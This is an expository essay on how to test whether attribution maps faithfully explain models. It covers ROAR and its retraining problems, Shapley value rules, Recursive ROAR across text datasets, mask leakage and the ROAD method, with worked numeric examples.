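Hooker and colleagues treat the fixed model's early loss of accuracy as misleading. One can defend that reading by defining importance as a property of the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important if it is statistically dependent on the label. By this definition, the 12 features are unimportant, and any test that rewards a map for highlighting them is wrong.

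But an attribution map is supposed to describe a model, and this model has non-zero weights on all 12 of these features. It reaches 84.8% accuracy by using them to cancel noise. Without them, the noise remains and accuracy falls to 57.7%, which correctly reflects the model's reliance on them.

The altered inputs differ from the training data, where no example has strong shared noise in four features but none in the other 12. This matters less for a linear model than for a deep network, because a linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input.

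Giles Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show the difference for a related test that shuffles one feature's values among the examples (Sara Hooker wrote the ROAR paper). They simulated ten features with known effects, two of them strongly correlated. The test ranked these two above three other features with the same true effect when it used random forests or neural networks, but kept the right order with linear models. The forests and networks had to extrapolate to combinations of values absent from the training data, and they predicted poorly there.

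In the sixteen-feature example, by contrast, all of the lost accuracy comes from the model's dependence on the deleted features. Unfamiliar input probably explains much of ResNet-50's fall to 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but noise cancellation may contribute too. Kindermans and colleagues found that, in the image network VGG16, a direction learned from the data captured more information about a neuron's output than the neuron's weights did. They take this as a sign that deep networks, like their linear example, use many of their weights to filter out distracting input.

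A random baseline only partly rescues the fixed-model test here. After one, four or 12 deletions, the worst ranking leaves more accuracy than random deletion does, so the test correctly rates it as worse than chance. After eight, it leaves slightly less, and the test would rate it as better. (With this choice of d, the noise happens to cancel in many random sets of eight features.)

Retraining does not always protect against suppressors either. If the fourth entry of d is changed from −1 to 1, the shared noise enters every feature in the same way, and the full model reaches 83.3%. Without the 12 features, both the fixed and retrained models fall to 53.2%, because the remaining four features cannot be used to cancel the noise. ROAR would then count the 12 features as important, although they still contain no information about the label. Haufe and colleagues make the same criticism of deletion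 tests in general, including ROAR and its fixed-model predecessor.

In the original example, ROAR rejected a set of features that a new model could replace. Fixed-model evaluation measures which features this model uses, while retraining measures which features a model of this kind needs, so a ranking can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Even saying that a model "uses" a feature can be ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues consider a feature X₁ = Y − X₂, where Y is the label and X₂ is unrelated to it. The best model adds the two features and returns Y. When X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes by the opposite amount, so the output stays the same. But a deletion test overwrites only the recorded value of X₂, which changes the output. This distinction would matter for a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may treat the attribute as evidence about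 the applicant, or it may use the attribute to remove its influence from other features. Deleting the attribute could lower accuracy in either case.

### True to the model or true to the data

The same disagreement appears throughout the literature on Shapley values, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Calculating it requires a rule for computing the output while some features are still unknown. The interventional rule draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational rule draws them from the values that usually go with the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the interventional rule makes an explanation true to the model and the observational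 rule makes it true to the data.

In the sixteen-feature example, these two rules reproduce the gap between the fixed and the retrained model. Suppose only the first four features are known. Under the interventional rule, the other 12 average out to zero, and the model has 57.7% accuracy, the same as the fixed model. The observational rule estimates the other 12 from the first four, and the model can use these estimates to cancel the shared noise. Its average output is then exactly that of the retrained model, with 83.3% accuracy. The two match because the original output is the best linear estimate of the label from all 16 features, and the best estimate of that output from four features is also the best estimate of the label from those four. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) states the general result that, if a model is optimal, averaging out a feature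 under the observational rule is equivalent to refitting the model optimally without it. Retraining therefore belongs on the "true to the data" side, at least when both models are close to optimal.

The observational rule can give credit to features that are not inputs to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The rule gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. Critics consider this a plain error, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can also be useful, for example to detect that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through its correlates.

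The interventional rule has the weakness already familiar from pixel deletion: it evaluates the model on combinations of values that could not occur.

Chen and colleagues think that the right choice depends on the application, and they give an example favoring each option. One example is loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value of a feature is exactly the change in the score when that feature moves to its average.

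The other application was a search for genes that influence the response to a drug. The researchers used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with L1 regularization. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. Applying the interventional rule to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, worked about as well and took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

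Chen and colleagues write that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications of explainable AI, since the goal there is to explain the model itself. If they are right, fixed-model evaluation addresses the better question for most attribution maps, and its difficulty lies in the unfamiliar inputs it creates. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two rules as a source of controversy.

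### Refitting without a variable

Statisticians have long measured a variable's importance by refitting the model without it. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed a version called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which measures how much the prediction error on new data grows after the refit. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, also offers LOCO for groups of variables and the reverse procedure, which trains a model on a single variable and compares it to a model with no variables. LOCO and the reverse procedure resemble ROAR and KAR, respectively.

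According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, a non-zero LOCO score for optimal models implies that the variable is related to the label once all the other variables are known. Such a variable can still be useless on its own. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that a suppressor is independent of the label but becomes dependent on it when the other feature is known. In the sixteen-feature example, the 12 features without z have a group score of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between 84.8% and 83.3%.

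In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) distinguish this measure from *model reliance*, which describes a single model. Model reliance is the model's error after a variable's values have been swapped between examples, divided by its normal error, so a value of 1 means no reliance. They call the change after refitting *algorithm reliance*, because the two models share a fitting procedure. They state that it does not measure how much either model relies on the variable, an objection that also applies to ROAR.

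With the 12 features swapped as a group, the full model's error rises from 15.2% to 44.5%, a model reliance of about 2.9. The retrained model ignores those features, so its reliance on them is 1, yet its accuracy is only 1.5 points lower. Two models can be almost equally accurate and still differ greatly in which features they use. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range of reliance among all models whose error is close to the best. If the lowest value is high, every good model relies heavily on the variable. A large accuracy drop under ROAR supports that conclusion only for the architecture and training procedure used in the experiment.

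Swapping values freely has the extrapolation problem that Hooker and Mentch describe, and one remedy they recommend is retraining the model without the feature. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) identify a similar problem, but some of their remedies keep the model and restrict the swaps to plausible combinations. Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the one that defined model reliance through free swaps.

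LOCO removes the same variable from every example, but on photographs ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the theory behind LOCO does not directly apply. The artificial data cannot test this difference, because each ranking in the sixteen-feature experiment is used to remove the same features from every example.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) applied ROAR to tabular data, with a separate feature ranking for each example. One task was to predict the mass of a pair of electrons from 16 measurements of a particle collision, eight of which can be calculated from the other eight. With the model fixed, deletion clearly separated Kernel SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, from a random order. The area between the deletion curve and a straight line was 16.75 for Kernel SHAP and −0.27 for the random order. After retraining, the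 error rose in almost a straight line as more features were deleted, so deleting the supposedly important ones first made little difference.

Hama and colleagues suggest that the rankings may have missed the features that matter for accuracy, or that a retrained model could reconstruct the missing measurements from the others. They also warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly, because ROAR concerns the model's overall accuracy while their fixed-model tests concern individual predictions.

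## Redundant words: recomputing the explanation after each deletion

Hama and colleagues suspected that their retrained models had reconstructed missing measurements from the remaining ones. The same can happen with text, because writers often repeat information. Madsen and colleagues use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it" as an example. If a sentiment classifier relies on "great" and ignores "liked", a faithful map ranks "great" first and scores "liked" near zero. But if a researcher deletes "great" and trains a new network, that network can learn to use "liked" instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and ROAR rates the faithful map poorly.

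Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raised the same objection and found such redundancy in a collection of dog and bird images. The background always matched the animal, and a single network could classify accurately from the animal, the background or both. They point out that redundancy can also make fixed-model evaluation misleading. If either of two words is enough for a model to predict "positive", deleting one leaves the output unchanged, so whichever word the researcher deletes first looks useless.

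Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace the problem to ROAR's assumption that deleting the features most important to the model leaves almost no mutual information between the remaining features and the label. This assumption can fail because training does not force a network to use every informative feature.

### Recursive ROAR

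Madsen and colleagues' remedy is to compute new maps after every round of deletion:

1. Train the explained model on the intact texts.
2. Compute a map for every text and replace the top-ranked tenth of its words with a mask token, a placeholder that stands for a missing word.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its score on the masked test texts.
4. Use this new model to compute maps for the masked texts, and mask another tenth of the words.
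5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no words are left.
6. Run the same schedule with randomly chosen words as a baseline.

Plain ROAR would choose all ten deletions using the original model's maps. The recursive version, like recursive feature elimination, uses each newly trained model to choose the next deletion. The model trained without "great" relies on "liked", so an accurate map of that model ranks "liked" first, and the next round deletes it.

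### The relative area between curves

Madsen and colleagues summarise each curve in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let xᵢ be the fraction of words deleted at step i, bᵢ the score after random deletion and pᵢ the score after deletion guided by the maps. The number b_I is the score once every word is gone. Then

RACU = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(gᵢ + gᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(hᵢ + hᵢ₊₁)/2,

where gᵢ = bᵢ − pᵢ and hᵢ = bᵢ − b_I. The top sum is the area between the random curve and the map's curve. The bottom sum is the area for an imaginary ideal map that destroys all the usable information immediately. A positive RACU means that the maps did better than chance, and a negative one means that they did worse.

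Suppose the reviews are only five words long and half of them are positive. Two of the words, such as "great" and "liked", each reveal the label with certainty, and the other three are neutral. The explained model uses only "great", so a correct map gives the other four words a score of zero, and their order is random. A retrained model is always right if at least one of the two clues remains, and guesses otherwise.

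| Order of deletion | 0 deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| ROAR, correct map | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 14% |
| ROAR, wrong map with "liked" second | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Recursive ROAR, correct maps | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 57% |

For Recursive ROAR, the gaps to the random curve are 0, 0, 45, 35, 20 and 0 points. With steps of 0.2, the area is 0.2 × (45 + 35 + 20) = 20. The distances from the random curve to 50% are 50, 50, 45, 35, 20 and 0, which gives an area of 0.2 × (25 + 50 + 45 + 35 + 20) = 35. The RACU is 20/35, or 57%.

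Under plain ROAR, the correct map scores much lower than a map that wrongly gives "liked" a high rank. The correct map's accuracy curve declines steadily because "liked" disappears early from some reviews and late from others. Hooker and colleagues expected a sharp drop in accuracy to reveal redundancy, but accuracy drops sharply only if most examples lose their last copy of the information at about the same removal fraction.

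The same formula can summarise the image experiments. Using the ImageNet accuracies reported above and a chance accuracy of 0.1% at full deletion, VarGrad has a RACU of about 37% and the plain gradient about −3%. However, a single score doesn't show where a method's accuracy curve crosses the curve for random deletion. Guided backpropagation did better than random deletion at 10% but worse at higher fractions, and the areas between the curves partly cancel.

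### Eight datasets and two kinds of network

Madsen and colleagues tested a BiLSTM with attention and RoBERTa, training every variant with five random seeds. The BiLSTM processes a text in both directions, and attention then gives each word a weight when combining them. RoBERTa is larger and was pretrained to predict masked words in a large amount of text. Retraining it means fine-tuning the pretrained network again, so each retrained model starts from weights that already reflect what "liked" usually means.

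The four importance measures are attention, the gradient, input × gradient and integrated gradients. Attention uses the BiLSTM's word weights as the map. Earlier researchers had rejected it as an explanation because it correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that this argument assumes the comparison measures are faithful.

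The eight datasets cover quite different tasks:

- SST and IMDB contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative, as single sentences and as whole reviews.
- SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
- Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records to classify by diagnosis.
- bAbI-1, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3 contain short artificial stories with a question that requires one, two or three facts from the story.

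In tasks with two texts, the researchers mask only one of them. A network tested on SNLI can still use the second sentence after the first is fully masked, and a bAbI network can always use the question. Always choosing the most common answer scores 51% on SST but only 19% on bAbI-2, so the same fall in points would mean different things on the two datasets. RACU corrects for this by dividing by how much performance the network could lose.

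In their later paper, Madsen and colleagues list these Recursive ROAR scores for RoBERTa, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Importance measure | RACU on SST | RACU on bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1% (23.9–27.7) | 57.8% (55.8–59.8) |
| Input × gradient | 18.6% (14.0–22.7) | 48.1% (44.6–51.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 32.9% (31.4–34.7) | 42.0% (37.2–45.8) |

All three measures do better than chance on both tasks, but integrated gradients is the best on the film reviews in SST and the worst on the stories in bAbI-2. The network architecture is the same for both tasks. The interval for integrated gradients does not overlap with that of the plain gradient on either dataset, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the reversal.

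The effect of recursion is clearest on the Diabetes records, where the gradient counts as faithful under Recursive ROAR but not under plain ROAR. This reversal is plausible because hospital records are long and contain much redundant information. The same diagnosis may appear by name, through a drug and through a test result, so a network trained without one of these can use another.

The main conclusion of Madsen and colleagues is that the faithfulness of an importance measure depends on both the model and the task. This differs from the image results of Hooker and colleagues, where the same two methods performed best on all three datasets. It also contradicts general claims that attention is or is not faithful. Other researchers reached the same conclusion by planting artificial clues in real texts and checking whether the importance measures detected them, so the dependence on the task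 is unlikely to come only from the recursive procedure.

### The check on artificial data

Madsen and colleagues ran plain ROAR and the recursive version on the sixteen-feature data, and only the recursive version matched the true order of importance.

The weight formula derived earlier suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the first three of 16 features contain the signal at full strength, the fourth contains it at 0.3 times that strength, and all 16 contain the shared noise equally. The full model's weights are then 0.79 for features 1 to 3, 0.09 for feature 4 and −0.21 for each of the other 12. A map that ranks features by absolute weight puts feature 4 last, behind the 12 features without any signal. Plain ROAR deletes the three strong features and then the 12 without signal, and the retrained model's accuracy stays between 57% and 59% from the third deletion to the fourteenth.

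A model retrained without the three strong features has a weight of 0.28 on feature 4 and −0.02 on the others. The recursive version therefore deletes feature 4 next, and accuracy falls to 50%. In the earlier version of the example, where all four signals are equally strong, the four features have the largest weights from the start, so recursion makes no difference.

This check compares a ranking with the features that contain the signal in the data, so a ranking can fail it and still be accurate about the model. The full model gives feature 4 less weight than the 12 noise features, so the first ranking described that model correctly. This limitation matters for the rest of the experiments.

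### What the later rounds measure

In the five-word example, Recursive ROAR no longer penalizes the correct map, but it gives a wrong map the same score. Suppose the first map ranks "liked" first, although the explained model uses only "great". The first round then deletes "liked", the new model uses "great", and an accurate map of the new model leads to the deletion of "great" in the second round. Accuracy goes from 100% to 100% to 50%, and the RACU is 57%, both the same as before.

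Fixed-model evaluation would distinguish the two maps after one deletion. The explained model's accuracy falls to chance (50%) when "great" is deleted but stays at 100% when "liked" is deleted.

In the real experiments, the explained model's maps determine only the first tenth of the deletions. Every later tenth depends on maps of retrained models. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) objects even to plain ROAR because a retrained model can use different parts of the input. Recursion takes the procedure further from the original model, since most of the maps also come from retrained models. Madsen and colleagues later accepted a similar criticism. In 2023 they called the model that Recursive ROAR measures a proxy and wrote that retraining makes it impossible to comment on the faithfulness of the deployed model.

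The procedure is easier to defend as a test of an attribution method than of a particular map. If using gradients removes the useful words quickly over ten rounds, gradients probably identify important words reliably for this architecture and dataset. That would be a reason to prefer them to another method when explaining a similar network. The higher score on Diabetes supports this kind of claim, but it does not show that the gradient maps of the original Diabetes model were correct, because the improvement came from maps of later models.

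### Step size, leakage and cost

Recomputing the maps only helps between rounds. Within a round, all the deletions are based on one model's maps, which don't account for redundancy among the words deleted or kept. Suppose a 1,000-word record contains six words that each reveal the diagnosis, and every model in the series uses just one of them. Each round deletes 100 words, of which only one mattered to the current model. The other 99 may include another of the six by chance, but removing all six could take six rounds and 600 deletions. If each round deleted only one word, six deletions would be enough.

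Each of the ten rounds removes only a word or two from an SNLI sentence but far more words from a hospital record, so part of the difference in RACU between datasets may reflect the length of the texts. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing one token (a word or part of a word) per round, but doing this for all of a 1,000-word record would take 1,000 rounds of training.

The choice of deleted words, like the choice of deleted pixels, can also leak the correct label to the retrained model. Madsen and colleagues think this leakage probably explains why some curves oscillate instead of falling steadily, and why the confidence intervals are wider than those of their later method, which avoids retraining.

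Recursive ROAR needs as many training runs as plain ROAR for the same ten removal fractions, but it takes more computation because it needs new maps for the whole dataset in every round. SNLI has about 569,000 examples across its training, validation and test sets. Madsen and colleagues use 20 gradients per map for integrated gradients in their later paper. At that number, one set of maps takes about 11 million gradients, and the nine sets needed to reach 90% deletion take about 102 million for each seed. The rounds also have to run one after another, since each depends on the model from the round before, whereas a researcher with enough computers can train all of plain ROAR's models at once.

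### Other ways around redundancy

Cai and colleagues prefer KAR, where a map does well if it ranks any one copy of a clue highly. The correct map with "great" on top does well, but so does a wrong map with "liked" on top, so KAR still cannot show which word the explained model used.

They therefore propose a more restricted version, which keeps the explained model's hidden layers unchanged and retrains only its last layer, the classification head. If the output of the hidden layers doesn't depend on "liked", a new head cannot use the word. This version tests the original model more closely than full retraining does, but a new head could still start to use "liked" if the hidden layers represent it and the original head gives it no weight. Cai and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up over KAR when they train with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs (passes through the data).

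Zhou and colleagues removed the redundancy from the data instead. They took pairs of similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random and added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image with one of the two new labels. The birds no longer predict the label, so any network with high accuracy must use the artefact. They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map for these networks should put almost all of its score inside the region that the artefact can alter. None of the five attribution methods did so consistently. SHAP came closest, with 69% of the total score inside a region that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. This result does not depend on which of several equivalent clues a retrained model uses, but it applies to networks trained on altered labels, and a method may behave differently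 on a network that can use many clues.

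## When the shape of the deleted region reveals the class

ROAR can give a correct map a poor score even when every clue occurs only once in an image. Rong and colleagues describe a network that classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR covers it in grey, on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The object is gone, but a new network can still classify every picture correctly by locating the grey area, so accuracy stays high and the correct map scores poorly.

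In this example the position of the hole reveals the class, a problem called mask leakage. The intact image already showed where the object stood, and the mask preserves that information when the deletion should have removed it. Computing the maps for the predicted class doesn't prevent this, because that precaution only stops a mask from adding information about the label that the image never contained.

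A mask can carry far more information than is needed to identify the class. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 2^474 ways to choose 102 of them. The choice of mask could therefore carry up to about 474 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common classes takes only about 3.3 bits.

### Separating the pixels from the mask

Let x′ be the altered image, M the mask and C the class. The accuracy that a retrained model can reach depends on I(x′; C), which Rong and colleagues call the evaluation outcome. To see what it consists of, add up the information that x′ and M together hold about the class, once starting with the mask and once starting with the image:

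I(x′, M; C) = I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M)

I(x′, M; C) = I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Both lines give the same total, so

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′),

or, in words,

evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigating term.

Feature information is what the altered image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the deleted positions alone reveal about the class. The mitigating term is what the mask would add about the class for someone who has already seen the altered image. This term is large, and offsets the mask information, when the fill makes it hard to tell which pixels were deleted.

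With a constant fill, a network can recover the mask by detecting pixels of exactly that colour. The mask then adds no information beyond the image, so the mitigating term is zero and all of the mask information goes into the evaluation outcome.

We can measure this in bits for the left-right case. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on either side and fills its half of the picture, while the other half is always the same plain background. Each intact picture then contains 1 bit of information about the class. Each map in the table deletes one half, which is filled with either grey or a perfect copy of the background.

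| Half deleted | Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigating term | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (correct map) | Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Random half | Grey | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Empty half (wrong map) | Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Object (correct map) | Background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Random half | Background | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
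| Empty half (wrong map) | Background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

With the grey fill, all three maps get the same score. Even the random mask leaves the full bit, because a picture with one grey half and one empty half must have had its object under the grey. With the background fill, the maps are ranked correctly. The correct map now makes all pictures identical, so learning the mask after seeing the picture would add a full bit of information about the class, which cancels the mask information. A fill that a network could detect in 40% of the pictures would give an outcome of 0.4 bits and a best accuracy of 70%.

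Rong and colleagues write that a test should measure only the feature information. The table doesn't support this. Feature information is zero for both the correct map and the wrong one, because in both cases the mask already reveals the class and the pixels add no information. The outcome under an invisible fill distinguishes the two maps. This is more a problem for the theory than for the remedy, because Rong and colleagues change the fill and still measure accuracy.

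Leakage distorts KAR scores in the opposite direction. Rong and colleagues imagine a map that masks images from the top down in one class and from the bottom up in the other, regardless of content. A retrained model can classify perfectly by the shape of the masked area, so KAR gives this meaningless map the best possible score.

### Why retraining makes the leak possible

The position of a hole helps a network predict the class only if the network has learned which positions go with which labels. The explained model was trained on intact photographs, so it could not have learned to connect grey on the left with the label "left". It may still react to a hole, as with the oval patch that a classifier mistakes for a balloon, but not because it has learned a link between position and label. A network trained on altered images could learn that link, but could not use it when tested on intact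 images.

ROAR removes pixels from both the training and test images to protect against distribution shift. This also makes leakage possible, because the model can learn from the labelled training images which shapes of deleted region go with each class, then use the deleted regions in the test images to predict the class.

### Classifying images from their masks alone

To find out how much real masks reveal about the class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it reached 84.5% accuracy on intact test images. They computed eight kinds of attribution map, using integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. Then they trained new networks on the masks alone, as black-and-white images. With masks from SmoothGrad over integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 10% for guessing.

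In another experiment, a small network with three convolutional layers had to find the mask in an altered image by classifying each pixel as original or filled in. When the fill was the mean colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigating term must be close to zero.

Rong and colleagues conclude that the pixel values hardly matter to the evaluation, which is a stronger claim than these two experiments support. The experiments show that a retrained model could do nearly as well from the holes alone, but a model that has both holes and pixels may use both. A more direct test is to hide the holes and measure how far accuracy falls.

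### Noisy linear imputation

Ideally, the fill would make the altered image and the mask independent, but this is generally impossible, because if both are related to the class, they share at least that information. Rong and colleagues therefore require only that the altered image carry no information about the mask among images of the same class, and that the two share almost no information overall.

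Their practical solution relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is 0.89 horizontally or vertically and 0.82 diagonally. Noisy linear imputation sets each deleted pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

The eight weights add up to one. Diagonal neighbours get half the weight because they are two steps away on the pixel grid. If a neighbour is deleted too, its value is another unknown, and the computer solves the equations for all deleted pixels together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

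Take a grid of three rows and four columns, with brightness 0.2 in the two left columns and 0.8 in the two right ones. Delete the two middle pixels of the second row, p on the dark side and q on the light side. Their equations are

p = 1/6 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + q) + 1/12 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.267 + q/6

q = 1/6 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + p) + 1/12 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.567 + p/6

and the solution is p = 0.37 and q = 0.63. Noise of +0.04 and −0.07 would turn these into 0.41 and 0.56. The fill softens the edge between dark and light, but leaves no flat patch as the mean colour would. Without the noise, every filled pixel would equal the weighted mean of its neighbours exactly, and a network could find the mask by checking for that.

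The small detection network made far more mistakes with this fill than with the mean colour. However, Rong and colleagues ran this check on randomly chosen pixels. A map that marks a compact object leaves one large hole, and the equations fill its centre with a smooth surface. This is probably easier to detect than scattered filled pixels, so the check may overstate how well the fill hides real masks.

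They also tried a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce content that a second network misclassifies as real. It hid the masks even better, but it gave a dog new markings on its body and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. They also had to tune it, trying 16 combinations of settings for CIFAR-10 alone. They recommend noisy linear imputation because it takes less computation and is more stable.

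### What changes with the new fill

The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after deleting the pixels that SmoothGrad over integrated gradients ranks highest.

| Model and fill | 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, mean colour | 74.94 | 75.62 | 74.95 | 73.73 | 65.18 |
| Retrained, noisy linear | 69.72 | 67.28 | 67.52 | 66.46 | 60.37 |
| Fixed, mean colour | 44.06 | 21.99 | 14.67 | 11.50 | 10.90 |
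| Fixed, noisy linear | 67.66 | 54.05 | 45.63 | 36.87 | 24.55 |

The new fill lowers the retrained models' accuracy by five to eight points. This is the more direct test of leakage, and it suggests that visible holes did help these models. They keep most of their accuracy even with half of the pixels gone, which may be due to redundancy in the remaining pixels or to holes that the fill does not fully hide.

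The modest change in accuracy was enough to reorder the methods. When deleted pixels were replaced with the mean colour, SmoothGrad ranked worst of the four methods built on integrated gradients if the most relevant pixels were deleted first, and best if the least relevant were deleted first, as in KAR. Leakage would have this effect, because it raises accuracy in both tests and high accuracy is a good result only in KAR. With noisy linear imputation, both orders gave the same ranking, with SmoothGrad first, then plain integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

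This is almost the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues found on ImageNet, where SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed best by a wide margin. The choice of fill can't fully explain the difference, since those two methods did not lead on CIFAR-10 with the mean colour as the fill either.

Rong and colleagues measured agreement between tests by the Spearman correlation between their rankings of all eight methods. A value of 1 means that two tests rank the methods identically, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking reverses the other. The team repeated the experiment on Food 101 with a ResNet-50, training more than 1,000 models.

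| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food 101, mean colour | Food 101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two deletion orders, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Two deletion orders, both fixed | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and fixed, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and fixed, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

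With the new fill, the two deletion orders go from no agreement to fairly good agreement on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may have caused much of the earlier inconsistency. That is plausible for the retrained models, but agreement improved just as much for the fixed model, which never trained on images with deleted pixels and so could not have learned to infer the class from the shape of the deleted region. The fixed model's results more likely improved because the new fill differs less from ordinary image content than a grey patch does.

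The generative fill hides the mask best, but the two deletion orders agree less with it (0.32 for the retrained models and −0.07 for the fixed one) than with noisy linear imputation. Hiding the mask is therefore not enough to make the two orders agree. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

The results on Food 101 are weaker. With the model fixed, agreement between the two orders falls from 0.32 to −0.03 when noisy linear imputation replaces the mean colour. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the methods' curves are so close together that small differences can change the ranking. The warning is fair, but such close curves also mean that the test can hardly rank these methods on Food 101.

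### ROAD: the new fill without retraining

The last two rows of the table show the most consistent improvement. With noisy linear imputation, retraining hardly changes the ranking of the attribution methods on either dataset. Rong and colleagues therefore propose skipping retraining. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), deletes pixels from the test images, fills the holes by noisy linear imputation and measures the accuracy of the explained model.

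Evaluating without retraining saves about 99% of the computing time. On CIFAR-10, evaluating integrated gradients took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD on the same hardware. Rong and colleagues report ROAD's time as 0.9% of the time needed with retraining in one place and 0.7% in another. The smaller figure fits a comparison with retraining on the new fill, which took 4,686 seconds. A fixed model also needs attribution maps only for the test images, which make up a sixth of CIFAR-10.

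ROAD evaluates a fixed model, so it avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps describe. But its results match those from retrained models only in the order of the methods. At 50% deletion, the retrained model in the first table reaches 67.52% and the fixed one 45.63%, and at 90% the gap grows to almost 36 points. The filled images still contain a good deal of information that the explained model cannot use, so the distribution shift is smaller but has not disappeared.

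The agreement also need not hold for other models and data. In the sixteen-feature example, the fixed and retrained models lead to opposite conclusions about the features that cancel noise, and visible holes do not cause that disagreement.

In their final ranking, Rong and colleagues list VarGrad over guided backpropagation among the best methods when the most relevant pixels are removed first, but in the next sentence they list it among those that do badly in both orders. The second mention may be a slip for SmoothGrad over guided backpropagation, since deleting the top 10% of that method's pixels leaves the fixed model at 74.57%, compared with 67.66% for SmoothGrad over integrated gradients.

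### Explainers that encode the prediction

Gradient maps leak the class as a by-product of marking the object. Some explanation methods can learn to leak it systematically, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found for L2X and INVASE in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. Both methods train two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole image and chooses a few pixels as the explanation, and the predictor classifies an image in which only these pixels remain. Training rewards both networks for correct predictions.

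On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single selected pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network given all 784 pixels. The value of a single pixel gives almost no information about the digit, but its position can serve as a code. The selector classifies the digit and picks a position that stands for it, and the predictor learns which position goes with which digit.

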